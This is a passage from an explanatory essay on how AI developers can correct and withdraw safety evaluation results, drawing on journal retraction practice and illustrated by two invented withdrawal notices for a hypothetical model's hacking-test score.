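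Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that the updates didn't surprise him because test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He still wants companies that revise a score to say what changed about the test. This would take OpenAI little effort, and it matters for safety reviews as well as marketing. OpenAI also raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reverting it because the higher score came from a setting that customers can't buy. The higher score makes the new model's advance in hacking look smaller, so a safety reviewer who used that comparison would need to know which score was right.

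### What journals do

Scientific journals have dealt with unreliable results for much longer, and many follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Its *Retraction guidelines* (2019) advise editors to consider retracting a paper when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of a major error, such as a miscalculation, or because of fabrication. COPE has long held that retraction is mainly meant to correct the literature, not to punish the authors, and that the retracted paper should stay on the journal's website with a clear notice. A developer can likewise withdraw a result without accusing anyone.

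COPE has since revised the guidelines. Much of the revision targets fraud, including paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* identifies the new text as version 3 and notes that COPE also published separate guidance on expressions of concern, which journals issue when they have serious doubts about a paper but can't yet settle them. One would have suited E2 while its evaluator was still checking which software image it had used.

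The revision also covers problems that affect many papers at once. Journals should state explicitly when a retraction is part of a larger batch (Library Learning Space, 2025). If the faulty image had spoiled five of the developer's tests, five notices without cross-references would make one large problem look like several small ones.

Publishers also distinguish corrections by importance. In *Amending the Scientific Record*, MDPI says that it records minor corrections, which don't affect the scientific content, in a footnote or at the end of the paper. If an error could affect how readers interpret the science, MDPI republishes the paper and issues a separate notice listing every change. AI developers could adopt this rule as it stands, keeping spelling corrections in the changelog and issuing a separate notice when a safety result changes.

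When a paper's errors are too extensive for a correction but the study is worth saving, the JAMA medical journals "retract and replace" it. They publish a corrected version with an explanation and keep the original available with its errors marked. This would have suited E1 if Model M had passed the rerun.

A notice is of little use if people don't see it. In 2024 the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, issued a recommended practice for communicating retractions. Under this practice, the publisher gives the notice its own permanent identifier, links it to the paper, and adds the word "retracted" to the paper's title. The publisher then sends this information to the indexes and databases people use to find papers. AI developers have no equivalent system, but they could mark a withdrawn result in the data files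 behind public leaderboards and collections of test scores.

### How old figures survive

Even with such a system, withdrawn results persist in medicine, where guidelines have drawn on distorted reviews. Old AI test results can persist in similar ways.

The Opus 4 caption shows that an old figure can remain after a correction, even on the same page. Searching the card for "5%" would not have found "over 9×", which was calculated from the old number. A developer should therefore search for the name of the test and reread every sentence that relies on its results, including those that give rankings or averages.

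Developers also sometimes share figures before finalizing them. Forlini reports that OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra's score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and then published 99.99%. A journalist who wrote from the draft could have printed a number that never appeared in the announcement. The developer should send any correction to everyone who received the draft.

Downloaded copies are harder to correct. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, lists a further correction to that card on 14 April 2026. If the summary is right, anyone who saved the 8 April edition has an outdated card and cannot tell that from the file. Every edition should carry a version number and a link that always leads to the newest edition.

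Policy documents usually repeat a figure without its context. A hospital's purchasing file may record only that "independent and internal tests found Model M safe", with no mention of E1 or the 4%. Someone searching for the test would not find that sentence, so the developer's notice has to name the claim as well as the test. The developer should send the notice directly to customers it knows relied on the claim, as well as to anyone the law requires it to tell.

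### Two notices for Model M

The developer could publish the following notice when it withdraws E1. (The dates are invented.)

> **Model M: withdrawal of test result E1**
> 4 March 2027
>
> We no longer offer E1, our internal suite of 200 hacking tasks, as evidence that Model M is safe. Our system card reported that Model M solved 8 of the 200 tasks (4%). On 2 March one of our engineers found that a tool had failed to install in 50 of them, making them unsolvable. We have no corrected score, but with all the tasks working it could have been anywhere from 4% to 29%. E1 supported our claim that Model M cannot attack a small company network without expert help. We estimate that our confidence in this claim has fallen from 98% to 89%, below the 95% we require, though the fault does not show that the claim is false. An outside evaluator is checking whether its own test, E2, had the same fault.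 If it did, our confidence will fall to 75%. Since 3 March, only vetted customers have been able to let Model M run commands on other machines. We will rerun the 50 tasks and publish the result by 2 April, whatever it is. We ask readers to stop citing the 4% figure. The original system card remains online, marked with this notice.

Suppose that Model M then solves four of the repaired tasks and so fails the rule that the developer set before the original test.

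> **Model M: E1 remains withdrawn after a rerun**
> 24 March 2027
>
> We repaired the 50 faulty tasks and gave the same version of Model M one attempt at each. It solved 4. With the 8 it had solved among the other 150, its score is 12 out of 200, or 6.0% (95% interval 3.5 to 10.2%). Model M did not meet the standard we set before the original test, which required the upper end of this interval to be below 10%. This result does not show that Model M can attack a company network, but we cannot use E1 to argue that it can't. The outside evaluator has also confirmed that E2 had the same fault. Our confidence in the claim is now about 75%, below the 95% we still require. The restriction on running commands stays in place. The evaluator will repeat E2 by 30 April. Even a good result would raise our confidence only to about 89%, so we are also preparing a new test, which we expect to finish by 31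 July. If we still lack enough evidence then, we will decide whether to suspend the model. Our notice of 4 March remains online.

The headline of the second notice should give the present status of the evidence, because many customers will read nothing else. If it were more cheerful, such as "Rerun confirms low success rate of 6%", every word would be defensible, but those customers would think the problem was over.
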